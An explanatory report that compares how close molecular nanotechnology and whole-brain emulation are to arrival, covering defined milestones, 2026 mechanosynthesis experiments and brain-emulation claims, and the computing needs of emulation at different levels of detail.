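# Molecular nanotechnology or whole-brain emulation first: how to judge the order of two unbuilt technologies

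## The two technologies and what would count as their arrival

People have asked whether molecular nanotechnology or whole-brain emulation will arrive first since at least April 1998, when Tony B. Csoka put the question to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped that technology would transform human life. Nobody has built either technology. Molecular nanotechnology (MNT) means manufacturing in which machines position reactive molecules to build complex products, including more such machines, to atomic specification. Whole-brain emulation (WBE), which Csoka called by its older name, uploading, means a computer model that reproduces the internal causal workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would.

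Csoka thought the order would greatly affect how people evolved into what he called "Posthuman form". Four years earlier, in *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) had argued that once uploads were cheap to copy, they would multiply until wages fell to about the least an upload would work for, even as total wealth grew. Whichever technology comes second may therefore arrive in an economy that the first has already transformed.

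### Building with positioned molecules

K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, developed the idea of MNT in the 1980s and popularized it in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). MNT contrasts with ordinary chemistry, in which a chemist combines ingredients in an environment where they react and assemble themselves into the product (Posch, 2026, *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM*). The molecules meet at random, and the chemist steers them only by choosing the ingredients and conditions.

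Drexler proposed mechanosynthesis, in which machines make or break chemical bonds by positioning the reacting parts. In a typical design, a tool tip picks up a small reactive fragment, such as a pair of carbon atoms, and a positioning arm presses it onto a chosen site on the workpiece. If the fragment bonds more strongly to the workpiece than to the tip, it stays behind when the arm withdraws, and the tip picks up another. An assembler is a molecular machine that people could program to build many different structures this way. In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler moved from single assemblers towards something more like a desktop factory, in which many specialised molecular machines pass parts along.

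Cells, the usual precedent for molecular nanotechnology, show that programmable construction at the molecular scale is possible. A ribosome reads a strand of RNA and joins amino acids in the order the strand specifies, and some of the proteins it makes are parts of other ribosomes. But ribosomes make only proteins, in water, and each chain then has to fold into shape by itself. Drexler had in mind stiff materials such as diamond, with each part in place from the start.

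Most of what is now called nanotechnology is not molecular nanotechnology. Carbon nanotubes, the titanium dioxide particles in sunscreen and the fat droplets that carry mRNA vaccines all have dimensions measured in nanometres (billionths of a metre), but manufacturers make them in bulk with ordinary chemistry, without machines that put individual molecules in chosen positions. If such nanomaterials counted, nanotechnology would already have arrived ahead of whole-brain emulation.

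The definition of MNT includes self-copying because making useful amounts of material atom by atom requires a huge number of machines. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. Suppose, for illustration, that one machine places a million atoms a second. It would need 1.6 billion years to make the gram. Finishing in a day would take nearly 600 billion such machines. People could not build that many one by one, but a machine that copies itself could produce them in about 40 rounds of doubling.

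### Running a copy of a brain

WBE has three steps: scan a brain, interpret the scan, and run the resulting model. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes the version that many people expect to be feasible first. Technicians freeze a brain and work through it layer by layer, recording where the neurons are and how they connect. They then load this information into a computer model that also includes an accurate account of how neurons behave. The procedure destroys the brain. Chalmers also describes gradual uploading, in which tiny devices inside the living brain learn to imitate its neurons and replace them one at a time. That version requires some form of nanotechnology, so it cannot come before nanotechnology.

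*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes how laboratories now carry out the steps on small animals. Researchers fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image them, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that connect them. Much of how each cell responds cannot be inferred from this map, so researchers also need recordings from living brains to set the model's parameters and check its predictions.

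Hanson compared whole-brain emulation to porting software. A programmer can move a program to a new machine without understanding what the program does, if she understands the language it is written in. He argued that people might similarly copy a mind while knowing very little about thought, if they had a good enough model of the brain's small units (synapses, cells or clusters of cells) and of how each one changes as it interacts with its neighbours.

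A forecaster can leave open whether an emulation would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original, because WBE is defined by causal workings and behaviour. Chalmers leans towards thinking that an emulation would be conscious, but says he is unsure whether the original person would survive as the emulation.

Whether a model counts as a whole-brain emulation depends on both its behaviour and its internal workings, and much of the confusion about progress comes from people who look only at behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but need not reproduce what goes on inside. An emulation matches the outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biophysical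 detail, so it behaves like the original for the same reasons.

Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would recall the memory or report that there is none.

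Every model leaves something out, so we still need a standard for when a model has "the same internal dynamics" as a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on seven dimensions and set the levels a model must reach to count as a "minimal brain emulation".

| Dimension | Lowest grade | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | Random or artificial | Complete connectome with verified synapses |
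| Share of neurons | A small circuit | Roughly the whole body |
| Cell types | One type of neuron | Diverse types, possibly including cells other than neurons |
| Plasticity (change in connections) | None | Full, including growth and pruning |
| Neuron model | Simple units that do not spike | Neurons divided into compartments |
| Neuromodulation (chemical signals that alter how circuits respond) | None | Several interacting systems with feedback |
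| Time | None, or very coarse | Microseconds or faster |

A model that meets the minimum is only a candidate. Its faithfulness is measured separately, by how closely its predictions match the biological original. The paper also defines "whole brain", a term other researchers use loosely, to mean that a model includes at least 90% of the neurons in the brain it represents.

### Two ladders

Each technology has several events that could reasonably count as its arrival. From here on, "milestone" means a stated, checkable event of this kind. The years in the last column of the table below are invented, only to show how the choice of milestone affects the answer.

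| Technology | Milestone | Illustrative year |
|---|---|---|
| MNT | A machine carries out a single positioned reaction | Already reached |
| MNT | A programmable assembler builds many different structures | 2060 |
| MNT | A system copies itself and makes large products | 2075 |
| WBE | Worm (302 neurons) | 2032 |
| WBE | Fruit fly (about 140,000) | 2038 |
| WBE | Mouse (tens of millions) | 2055 |
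| WBE | One human (about 86 billion) | 2070 |
| WBE | Affordable human emulations | 2080 |

Experimenters are now on the lowest MNT rung. Posch discusses a 2026 experiment in which Cowie and colleagues made carbon structures by mechanosynthesis with a scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument that brings a very sharp tip to within about a nanometre of a surface. No one has yet reached the lowest WBE rung, even though the worm's connectome dates from 1986. Zanichelli and colleagues scored published brain models on ten dimensions and found none that did well on all ten, and no laboratory had yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once.

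Suppose a forecaster believes every date in the table. Asked whether a programmable assembler or the first human emulation will come first, she says MNT, by ten years. If the assembler is replaced with a system that copies itself, she says WBE, by five. If the human emulations also have to be affordable, she says MNT again. She gives all three answers without changing any of her dates. There are fifteen ways to pair an MNT milestone with a WBE milestone, and on these dates MNT comes first in eight of them and WBE in seven.

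In *Re: Uploading and Nanotech*, one of the first replies to Csoka, deluxe (1998) expected nanotechnology first, though "not in the advanced form consisting of tiny robots". deluxe then took Csoka to be asking about the singularity, a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes so fast and deep that ordinary expectations fail. Early nanotechnology would probably not bring that about, deluxe reasoned, so the first advance on that scale would most likely be uploading. deluxe attributed this to an overactive imagination rather than science, and it is not evidence about dates. The two answers are consistent because they address different questions, but a tally that recorded each reply only as "nanotech" or "uploading" would have omitted one of them.

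Affordability has its own rung because of Hanson's economics. His essay supposes that human-level artificial intelligence is hard to design, and the "first" in its title means before such AI, not before nanotechnology. In his example, someone offers to pay for a copy of an upload who works as a contract lawyer. She might well agree if the copy could earn enough to find its life worth living. The copy could even borrow the money for its hardware and repay it from its wages. If a few uploads reason like this and nobody stops them, they go on copying until the wage for contract law drops to about the lowest any of them will accept, and a large fraction of the profession consists of copies of one person. Ordinary population growth has never worked this fast, because children take years to raise and train, while a copied lawyer can start work at once. Hanson concluded that everyone could do better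 by accepting uploads, or at worst taxing them, than by trying to delay or segregate them.

This argument depends on the cost of each additional copy. Hanson thought that a very expensive uploading procedure would slow the displacement of human workers but not prevent it, because one trained mind can be copied to fill any number of jobs. But if running each emulation took a billion dollars of computing a year, the first human WBE would be a scientific sensation with no effect on wages. Some of Hanson's scenarios also assume that MNT already exists. His seven-millimetre-tall uploads, which live about 260 times faster than people, have brains made of the nanomechanical computers that Drexler had designed.

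### Three announcements from 2026

Three projects made news in 2026 with language that seems to place them high on one ladder or the other.

The most publicised claim came in March, when Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reported that the company claimed to have emulated more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and Eon's chief executive appeared to confirm on social media that the company had uploaded a fly.

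Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is much more modest. The team joined previously published models of a fly's brain, visual system and body. The main brain model comes from a 2024 paper whose first author, Philip Shiu, is Eon's head of engineering. It takes its wiring from a fly connectome and treats each neuron as a leaky counter that adds up incoming signals and fires when the total passes a threshold. The body is a separate physics simulation with 87 joints, and it exchanges information with the brain model every 15 milliseconds. When a virtual leg touches sugar, the program activates the model's taste neurons. The brain model computes the resulting activity, and the program reads a handful of the descending neurons, which carry commands to the body and number more than a thousand in a real fly. Two of the neurons it reads, for instance, are involved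 in turning, and one sets forward speed. Controllers trained to imitate real flies then move the legs.

Eon's engineers acknowledge that they chose by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body. They also say the visual system is currently somewhat "decorative", with little influence on what the fly does, and that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. They warn against treating the result as proof that wiring alone is enough to recover a fly's whole behaviour.

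The most damaging objection is that the body model already contains the walking, as the Carboncopies Foundation, a group that promotes WBE and so has no obvious wish to see it fail, argues in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. The connectome triggers ready-made routines, and a body that can balance and step by itself will turn even a noisy or badly timed signal into fly-like movement. A viewer of the video therefore can't tell whether the brain model is right. To find out, researchers would have to compare activity inside the model with activity inside real flies.

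In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her team attached a nematode worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body. They trained the connections between the two with deep reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a network by trial and reward. The fly walked even though its connectome came from a worm, so realistic walking is very weak evidence that the brain controlling a body is the right one.

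This counts against Eon less clearly than the coverage suggested. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Eon also used deep reinforcement learning to connect its parts, but Eon itself describes hand-set links and controllers trained by imitation. If Eon's account is right, the sphinx tests a somewhat different design. The sphinx paper also has gaps. Its peer reviewers pointed out that worms move rhythmically too, so the training may have found a real rhythm in the worm's circuits and used it. They asked for the obvious controls, such as shuffling the connectome to see whether the fly still walks. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that any random network might do as well as Eon's when connected to the body in this way, and that nobody can tell because Eon has not published the specifics.

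Little dispute remains that the embodied fly falls short of an upload. Shiu accepted that it is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and said he might prefer "digital twin" or "embodied model". Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes Kenneth Hayworth, who co-founded the Brain Preservation Foundation and advises Eon, as saying that he had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Hanson, another of Eon's advisers, reposted the comment. On the seven dimensions, the model scores well for wiring and its share of neurons, but near the bottom for plasticity and neuromodulation. No whole-brain emulation of a fruit fly exists yet. Work on the wiring is further along. In September, Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced a complete map of the male fly's brain and central nervous system in *A connectomics milestone*.

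The second announcement was about the human brain and used the phrase "digital twin". The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported on 2 November that Stanford University's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years and to train an AI model on it. Each person will spend about 140 hours in scanners while watching, listening, remembering and describing. According to Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), one instrument will locate activity to about a millimetre and another will time it to about a millisecond. The finished model should predict how a human brain responds to a given input or task.

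Millimetre resolution is fine detail for a living human brain but far too coarse for an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues count about 16,000 identified cells in the one cubic millimetre of human cortex that researchers have imaged at the level of synapses. The Stanford team proposes that if a model has to match good recordings in space, time and behaviour all at once, it may end up with a finer picture of brain activity than any of the instruments provides, one that rivals recordings from inside the skull. Even if that is true, the project would still be off the WBE ladder, because nobody will scan the wiring of any participant and the model learns from many people at once. It resembles the diary model but is more ambitious. Researchers disagree even about its scientific value. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists are divided over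 whether models that predict brain responses will help anyone understand how brains work.

The third case concerns MNT. In October, Atomic Machines, a start-up in the San Francisco Bay Area, emerged from six years of secrecy with $250 million and a system it calls the Matter Compiler. *Atomic Machines exits stealth with $250M and a 50-microsecond switch* (Popa, 2026) traces the name to a machine in *The Diamond Age*, Neal Stephenson's novel about a society with mature MNT. The founder, Jeff Holden, compares the system to the ribosome. He described the company's mission as "on-demand, universal command of matter" (Holden, 2026).

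Atomic Machines' Matter Compiler seems to be programmable, in that different code yields a different working device, with moving parts and several materials, without new moulds or masks. *The Matter Compiler* contrasts this with existing micro-machine manufacture, where every device has needed its own process. The first product is a power relay for data centres. But the smallest features measure a few microns (thousandths of a millimetre), and a cube of diamond one micron on a side contains about 176 billion atoms. The company does not claim to position individual molecules. However well the machine works, it does not reach even the lowest MNT rung. A forecaster who had loosely defined arrival as a machine that builds other machines from code would now have to say that MNT had arrived.

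### The criteria

The rest of this report uses one milestone for each technology, so that forecasters who disagree are disagreeing about the same event. Other sensible people would set the thresholds a little differently.

Molecular nanotechnology (MNT) arrives on the first date when a system of machines, working from digital instructions and a supply of simple molecules, meets two requirements by mechanosynthesis. It must build a working copy of all its own molecular machinery, and the copy must be able to do the same. It must also make ten different products, each weighing at least a gram, to designs that outsiders supply. In the samples that outsiders inspect, fewer than one atom in a million may be out of place. Power supplies, vacuum chambers and control computers may come from ordinary factories. Making only nanomaterials or micron-scale parts does not count as arrival.

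WBE arrives when a computer model first passes two sets of tests designed by outsiders. The model must be built from a scan of one particular human brain and include at least 90% of its neurons. In the behavioural tests, it must converse as that person would, recall events that appear in no record its builders had, admit ignorance where the person would have, and keep what it learns over several simulated days. In the neural tests, its activity must match recordings from the person's brain that the builders did not use to fit the model, including responses to stimulation. A chatbot trained on a person's letters would not count, even if the person's friends found it convincing. The model may run at any speed and at any price.

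These two milestones are comparable because, after each, copying needs no further discovery. A molecular factory that has reproduced itself once can do it again, and an emulation is a file that can be copied. The comparison still favors WBE more than one requiring affordable emulation would, since it counts a single human emulation at any cost. Affordable emulation, which should come later, is the more relevant milestone for readers mainly interested in Hanson's argument about wages. Either milestone counts the same if AI systems design the assembler or trace the neurons.

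## Listing what molecular nanotechnology still needs

The most detailed plan for a molecular factory is still the one in Drexler's *Nanosystems*. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains letters in which Drexler summarised the plan for Richard Smalley, a Nobel-winning chemist who thought it impossible. In this desktop factory, the smallest devices would do the mechanosynthesis. Conveyors would carry the results to bigger devices that join them into bigger parts, and this would repeat until the product was large enough to pick up. Drexler calculated that, with well-chosen reactants, the smallest devices could each carry out about a million reactions a second and make errors as rarely as the switches in a computer.

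Building such a factory requires solving eight open problems, each a task that nobody yet knows how to do at the required scale and reliability. Engineers might tackle them in either of two orders, because supporters of MNT have proposed two routes.

### Two routes to the factory

Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who have worked on the theory of mechanosynthesis since the early 2000s, favour going straight to stiff materials. Experimenters would first use a scanning probe microscope, which can position a probe to within a fraction of an atom's width, to carry out single reactions at chosen points on a hard crystal. They would then add more kinds of reaction until they could build a machine part, and eventually a machine.

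Drexler has preferred to start from biology. *Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026) traces this idea to a 1981 paper in which Drexler proposed that designed proteins could lead to machines that hold reactive molecules in position. By 2003 Drexler was describing a series of stages. Chemists would begin with self-assembly, in which molecules jostle in a liquid until they settle into a stable arrangement, and use it to make simple molecular machines. These machines would give them some control over where reactions happen, which they could use to build better machines. They would repeat the process until they had the stiff, dry machinery of *Nanosystems*.

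The staged route starts with an advantage in quantity, since trillions of molecules can assemble at once in a test tube. Even a bacterial ribosome, with about 55 proteins and several strands of RNA, can assemble itself in one, according to the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter in a review that the US Congress requested. Researchers have since learned to fold DNA into programmed shapes and to design proteins with AI. But these products are soft, and most need water.

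*Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, a mid-2000s post on the British physicist Richard Jones's blog Soft Machines, argues that the staged route breaks down at the step from soft machines to a diamond factory. Soft machines work in water because they bend and because molecules constantly knock them about, whereas a diamond factory needs stiff parts and a near-perfect vacuum. Jones could not see how anyone would make that step, and he asked for a concrete proposal. He had no doubts about the soft machines themselves. In the comments he said he had found more than 500 papers citing one 1998 paper on DNA nanotechnology, but only a handful on MNT. So the staged route has many more people working on its early steps, but few of them are aiming for MNT.

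### The CBN experiments

The best evidence for the direct route comes from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company whose papers Freitas and Merkle have co-authored. This evidence took a long time to produce. One of the company's scientists joined its predecessor, Nanofactory Corporation, in 2008, and the Canadian Bank Note Company bought the firm in 2017, according to Somewhereville's page about him, *Frontiers of Longevity Science*.

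An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope forms its image from the small current that crosses the gap between its metal tip and the surface. To use the tip as a chemical tool, experimenters need to know which atoms are at its end. They usually don't, and the tip can change whenever it touches something. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) swaps the roles of tip and surface. The moving probe is a blunt silicon pyramid with a flat, crystalline top tens of nanometres across. Tall molecules of a single designed type stand on the surface opposite. When the probe passes over one of them, the molecule acts as the sharp tip and produces an image of the probe. The molecules also serve as the tools for building on the probe.

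Each tool molecule has three legs that grip the surface and a rigid carbon cage containing one germanium atom. A pair of carbon atoms sticks up from the germanium, capped with an iodine atom. Raising the voltage knocks off the iodine and leaves the carbon pair highly reactive. In the first test, the team lined up an activated molecule with one hydrogen atom on the probe, set the voltage to zero so no current flowed, and brought the two together in steps of 50 picometres (trillionths of a metre), less than half the length of the carbon pair. According to the team's calculations, an energy barrier blocks the reaction at a distance but vanishes as the gap closes, so the hydrogen transfers even in extreme cold. The transfer worked in 27 of 28 trials. The team could then move the same spot on the probe over an unused molecule, check the result and continue.

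In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used the same tool to add material. They worked at 4 K, four degrees above absolute zero, on silicon covered with hydrogen. They used voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms on opposite sides of a trough between rows of silicon atoms, which left two open bonds. They then activated a tool away from the site, centred it under the open bonds and increased the contact depth step by step, again at zero voltage, until the tool's carbon pair bonded to the silicon. As the tool withdrew, the bond between its germanium and the carbon broke, and the carbon pair settled across the trough.

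Each donation uses up a tool, so the team moved to a fresh molecule every time. They measured the yield of four successive operations:

| Operation | Successes | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Place one carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Add a pair to one of these, making a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Lengthen the other in the same way | 27 of 32 | 84% |

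Together, the four yields give about a 70% chance of completing the eight-carbon structure without a mistake. The largest pattern was an X made of nine carbon pairs, or 18 atoms. Single pairs stayed in place for days to weeks at low temperature.

The yield seems to fall as the site gets crowded, and every site in a machine part would be crowded. With only 32 trials in the last row, some of the drop could be chance, but Cowie and colleagues also saw the same wrong product recur at that step and at no other. They suspect that the incoming carbon, or the chain it forms, sometimes bonds to the neighboring finished chain.

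In a companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried the tool on bare silicon, which has no hydrogen layer to limit where the carbon can go. The tool donated its carbon pair in only 107 of 197 interactions (54%), and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The team then made a second tool to remove silicon atoms deliberately. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the pair more tightly, and shortened the legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in 63 of 63 trials at 4 K and in 100 of 100 at 77 K, about the temperature of liquid nitrogen. The team used it to cut an L-shaped pit by removing about ten atoms in sequence.

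A run of 163 trials without a failure doesn't establish a tiny error rate. By a standard rule of thumb, no failures in *n* trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3/*n*, here 1.8%. Theory can't yet establish a tiny error rate either. The calculated strengths of the two bonds that compete when the first tool withdraws differ by only about 1%, in favour of the carbon staying on the tool, but in practice the carbon nearly always stayed on the prepared silicon. Fuller simulations of the motion do predict the right result, but a designer who had only compared bond strengths would have expected the two outcomes to be about equally likely.

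CBN has a commercial interest in the method and has filed patents on it. It treats the underlying data as its intellectual property, though academics may request them.

### How errors add up

If each of *n* steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, all of them succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. At 93% a step, ten steps all succeed 48% of the time, and a hundred about 0.07% of the time. Even a block of diamond 18 nanometres on a side contains about a million atoms.

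Error correction could greatly reduce the error rate. For example, if an inspection after every step found and repaired 99% of failures, the error rate per step would fall from 7% to 0.07%.

| Errors left per step | 10 steps all right | 100 steps all right | 1 million steps all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (no correction) | 48% | 0.07% | Practically never |
| 0.07% (99% of failures repaired) | 99% | 93% | Practically never |
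| One in a million | Over 99.99% | 99.99% | 37% |

The milestone allows fewer than one atom in a million to be out of place. To get there from a 7% failure rate, inspection and repair would have to miss no more than about one failure in 70,000. CBN can inspect the result with the same microscope that does the chemistry, but the images still need interpretation. The team identified the four-carbon chain partly by comparing its image with a simulated one, which has a feature that the real image lacks. They attribute the difference to limited resolution, which is reasonable for one new structure, but interpreting each image this way would be impractical in a factory.

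Repair can also require separate reactions. If a tool leaves the site unchanged, the operator can try again, but other failures cause damage. In nine of the 24 failures in the carbon experiments, the tool took a hydrogen atom from a neighbouring site, and undoing that requires putting a hydrogen atom back. Researchers bonded single hydrogen atoms to silicon mechanically in 2017, so this repair looks feasible. Blue and colleagues have shown one correction so far, using another tool to pick up a stray silicon atom that an operation had left on the surface.

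A factory can also discard bad parts before using them. The National Research Council pointed out that manufacturers and living things both do this, so that each stage starts with good components. If a product takes 100 steps and each step succeeds 93% of the time, an operator who checks only at the end would need about 1,400 attempts, or 140,000 steps, for each good product. If she instead builds it from ten blocks of ten steps each and discards the faulty blocks, she needs to make about 21 blocks, which takes about 210 steps. The example assumes that she spots every bad block and that joining the good ones never fails. It also assumes that she can detach a finished block and move it, which nobody has done with the CBN structures.

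### The eight open problems

The table gives the closest demonstration for each problem, from either route.

| Open problem | Closest demonstration | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable reactions | Removing hydrogen and silicon, adding carbon pairs | A set large and accurate enough to build a machine part |
| Rechargeable tools | A fresh molecule for each operation | A tool that reloads and works again |
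| Error detection and correction | Images after each step, one kind of repair | Fast, automatic repair of most failures |
| Three-dimensional structures | Four-carbon chains, shallow pits | A solid object built up layer by layer |
| Moving parts | Protein motors | Stiff bearings, gears and motors |
| Parallel operation | Self-assembly in liquids | Many positioned tools at work together |
| Self-copying | Living cells | A machine that builds all its own molecular machinery |
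| Operation outside extreme cold and vacuum | Silicon removal at 77 K, in vacuum | Positioned assembly of stiff parts in ordinary conditions |

The difficulty of the first problem depends on whether a reaction that works in one place will work in another. In Soft Machines' *Quotations for the week*, Jones argued against Chris Phoenix, an advocate of MNT, that it often won't. A step that suits one bond may fail on another, so engineers would have to perfect a separate operation for each situation. The CBN results give this some support, since the same tool donated carbon 93% of the time at a prepared site but 54% on bare silicon. They also show that preparing the site can prevent most of the failures. The repertoire of reactions is growing slowly. Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025) describes a tool that presents a single carbon atom with two hydrogens,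 nearly the smallest useful building unit for carbon structures.

Single-use tools suit an experiment, where the next molecule is a short move away, but they suit a factory badly. The part of CBN's tool that stays behind weighs more than ten times as much as the two carbon atoms it delivers, so a gram of product would use up over ten grams of carefully made molecules. The factory would also have to keep replacing the surfaces that hold those molecules. Freitas and Merkle have studied recharging used tools in theory, but the CBN papers don't demonstrate it.

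#### Stiff parts that move

Most of Jones's objections concern moving parts. Living things contain many molecular motors, and the National Research Council describes one that researchers built into an artificial device and switched off and on by adding and removing zinc. But the gears and bearings in *Nanosystems* exist only as designs and simulations.

Jones's first doubt was whether the parts would keep their shape. Designers drew them with software that assumes a structure is stable if every atom has the right number of bonds and no bond is too distorted. But real surfaces often rearrange even when a structure meets both conditions, and small machine parts are mostly surface. Some tiny diamond clusters, for example, grow a skin of graphite-like carbon. One of his readers replied that a graphite skin might be useful, for instance by changing the friction. Even if so, the designer would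 still need to know in advance which parts will grow one.

Jones also worried about heat. At room temperature the parts would constantly flex and jitter. Drexler had calculated that the tip of a molecular arm could stay within an atom's width of its target. Jones agreed that this was necessary but thought it might not be enough, since whatever holds the arm would wobble too. Friction would add more heat, and where Jones could compare the friction estimates in *Nanosystems* with detailed simulations, the estimates were much too low. Another reader suggested running the machines slower and cooler, which would help with both problems but would sacrifice some of the speed that makes MNT attractive.

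The motor in *Nanosystems* is only an outline. It depends on electrons jumping a narrow gap between two different materials. The current changes exponentially with the width of the gap, so even slight jitter changes it a lot. Jones wanted someone to specify the design atom by atom and test it in simulation. A reader proposed powering early machines with lasers instead.

In June 2008, Freitas and Merkle answered a later article by Jones with a letter, reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*. They called several of his points "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers". Jones himself said there was no proof that Drexler's programme would fail. He wrote that if asked to referee a $50 million proposal for it, he would reject it but offer $2 million for preliminary studies. The two sides disagreed mostly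 about how much weight to give a lack of known obstacles when nobody has built the parts. The CBN experiments aren't evidence either way, because they produced nothing that is meant to move.

#### From one machine to many

CBN's microscope uses one tool at a time. Automation would speed it up, and researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have begun using AI to guide the placement of molecules. But making the milestone's gram-sized products would still require vast numbers of tools working in parallel.

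A self-copying machine must be able to make every kind of molecular part it contains, so its design depends on which reactions engineers can use. With only a few reactions, they can use only a few materials, and must design the arms, tools and motor from those alone. A missing reaction can therefore leave the machine without a part it needs. Drexler's motor, for example, needs two materials that hold their electrons with different strengths, and Jones thought that using metals would probably make the surfaces unstable.

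The milestone is less strict about cold and vacuum, since it sets no working temperature and lets the vacuum chamber come from an ordinary factory. But raw materials still have to enter without bringing in water or oxygen, which would stick to the machinery and damage it. *Nanosystems* sketches a molecular mill that would admit only chosen molecules. Jones objected that the natural pumps often cited as precedents are flexible and let some wrong molecules through. When a reader suggested a 100% effective filter, he replied that thermodynamics forbids it. The practical question is how much contamination a factory could tolerate. Another reader proposed aiming for a few errors per million, but nobody has built a stiff filter that good.

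### Is the chemistry possible at all?

Smalley's objections were more fundamental than Jones's, because if he was right, the first open problem has no solution. He argued in the September 2001 *Scientific American* that an assembler would need tiny fingers to control each atom in a reaction. The fingers would not all fit in the space available ("fat fingers"), and the atoms would stick to them and could not be released ("sticky fingers").

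Drexler replied in a 2003 open letter that he had never proposed such fingers. A machine would hold a reactive molecule by its existing bonds and bring it to the right place. The other atoms would need no fingers because they would stay attached to their neighbours.

Smalley then asked what would guide the reaction instead. Enzymes can do precise chemistry, he said, but they need water, and life's chemistry in water has never produced a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. Drexler answered that controlling the molecules' positions could largely guide the reaction. He said a machine can prevent most side reactions by keeping molecules apart until they are meant to react, and can then hold them together at the best angle while they vibrate against each other trillions of times a second. Smalley granted that pushing two molecules together would produce a reaction, "but most of the time it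 won't be the reaction you want". He expected very few reactions to work reliably this way.

The 2026 results settle part of this in Drexler's favour. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article in a newsletter for people interested in cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), argues that fat and sticky fingers proved to be design problems in these systems. The results support this, since a tool with no fingers, working without water, carried a carbon pair to a chosen site and released it more than nine times in ten. Even before the experiments, some critics of MNT thought Smalley's objections were flawed. In IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, Philip Moriarty, a surface scientist, said Smalley had misunderstood key points.

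The CBN team's results do not rule out Smalley's short list of workable reactions. The team has removed hydrogen and silicon, and added carbon pairs to silicon and to carbon, for a total of four reactions, all on one kind of crystal. The 54% yield on bare silicon is also close to what Smalley expected from pushing molecules together without further control. Moriarty thought Drexler had chosen the materials in *Nanosystems* cleverly, but saw no reason to think the method would extend to nearly every element. An assembler that works only with carbon, hydrogen and silicon might still meet the milestone if engineers can make all its machinery from those elements.

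In 2006, a National Research Council committee found that Drexler's arguments used accepted science but described devices nobody could yet build, and it compared them to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 work on rocket travel. It added that showing a structure would be stable does not tell anyone how to make it. The committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict which reactions such systems would eventually carry out, or their error rates, speed and energy efficiency. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations and link them to the theory.

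CBN has now done some of those experiments. They provide the first few reactions and measured error rates for this approach, though the lowest error rate anyone could reach is still unknown. Forecasters still have little evidence about the speed and efficiency of a whole factory beyond the kind of calculation the committee read in 2006.

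## Listing what whole-brain emulation still needs

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) lists the requirements for WBE. It followed a two-day workshop in Oxford whose participants included Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, the advocates of the direct route to MNT.

Sandberg and Bostrom, like Hanson, thought that people could copy a brain without understanding how it thinks, but that builders would still need some broader understanding to recognise which data matter and to test the result.

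Whole-brain emulation still needs ways to scan the brain's structure, record its activity, turn both into a working model, and run that model on a computer. How hard each step is depends on how small the modeled parts have to be.

### How much detail is enough?

Sandberg and Bostrom set out eleven levels of detail, adapted from a scheme John Fiala presented at the workshop. The table shows six of them, with rough estimates of the computing needed to run one human brain in real time. Spikes are the brief electrical pulses most neurons use to signal, and ion channels are pores that let charged atoms through a cell's membrane.

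| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | Each neuron's spikes and each synapse's state | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | Also ion channels, voltages and currents within each cell | 10,000 | 10²² |
| 6 | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 1 million | 10²⁵ |
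| 7 | Also protein concentrations and gene activity | 10 million | 10²⁶ |
| 10 | Every single molecule | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ |

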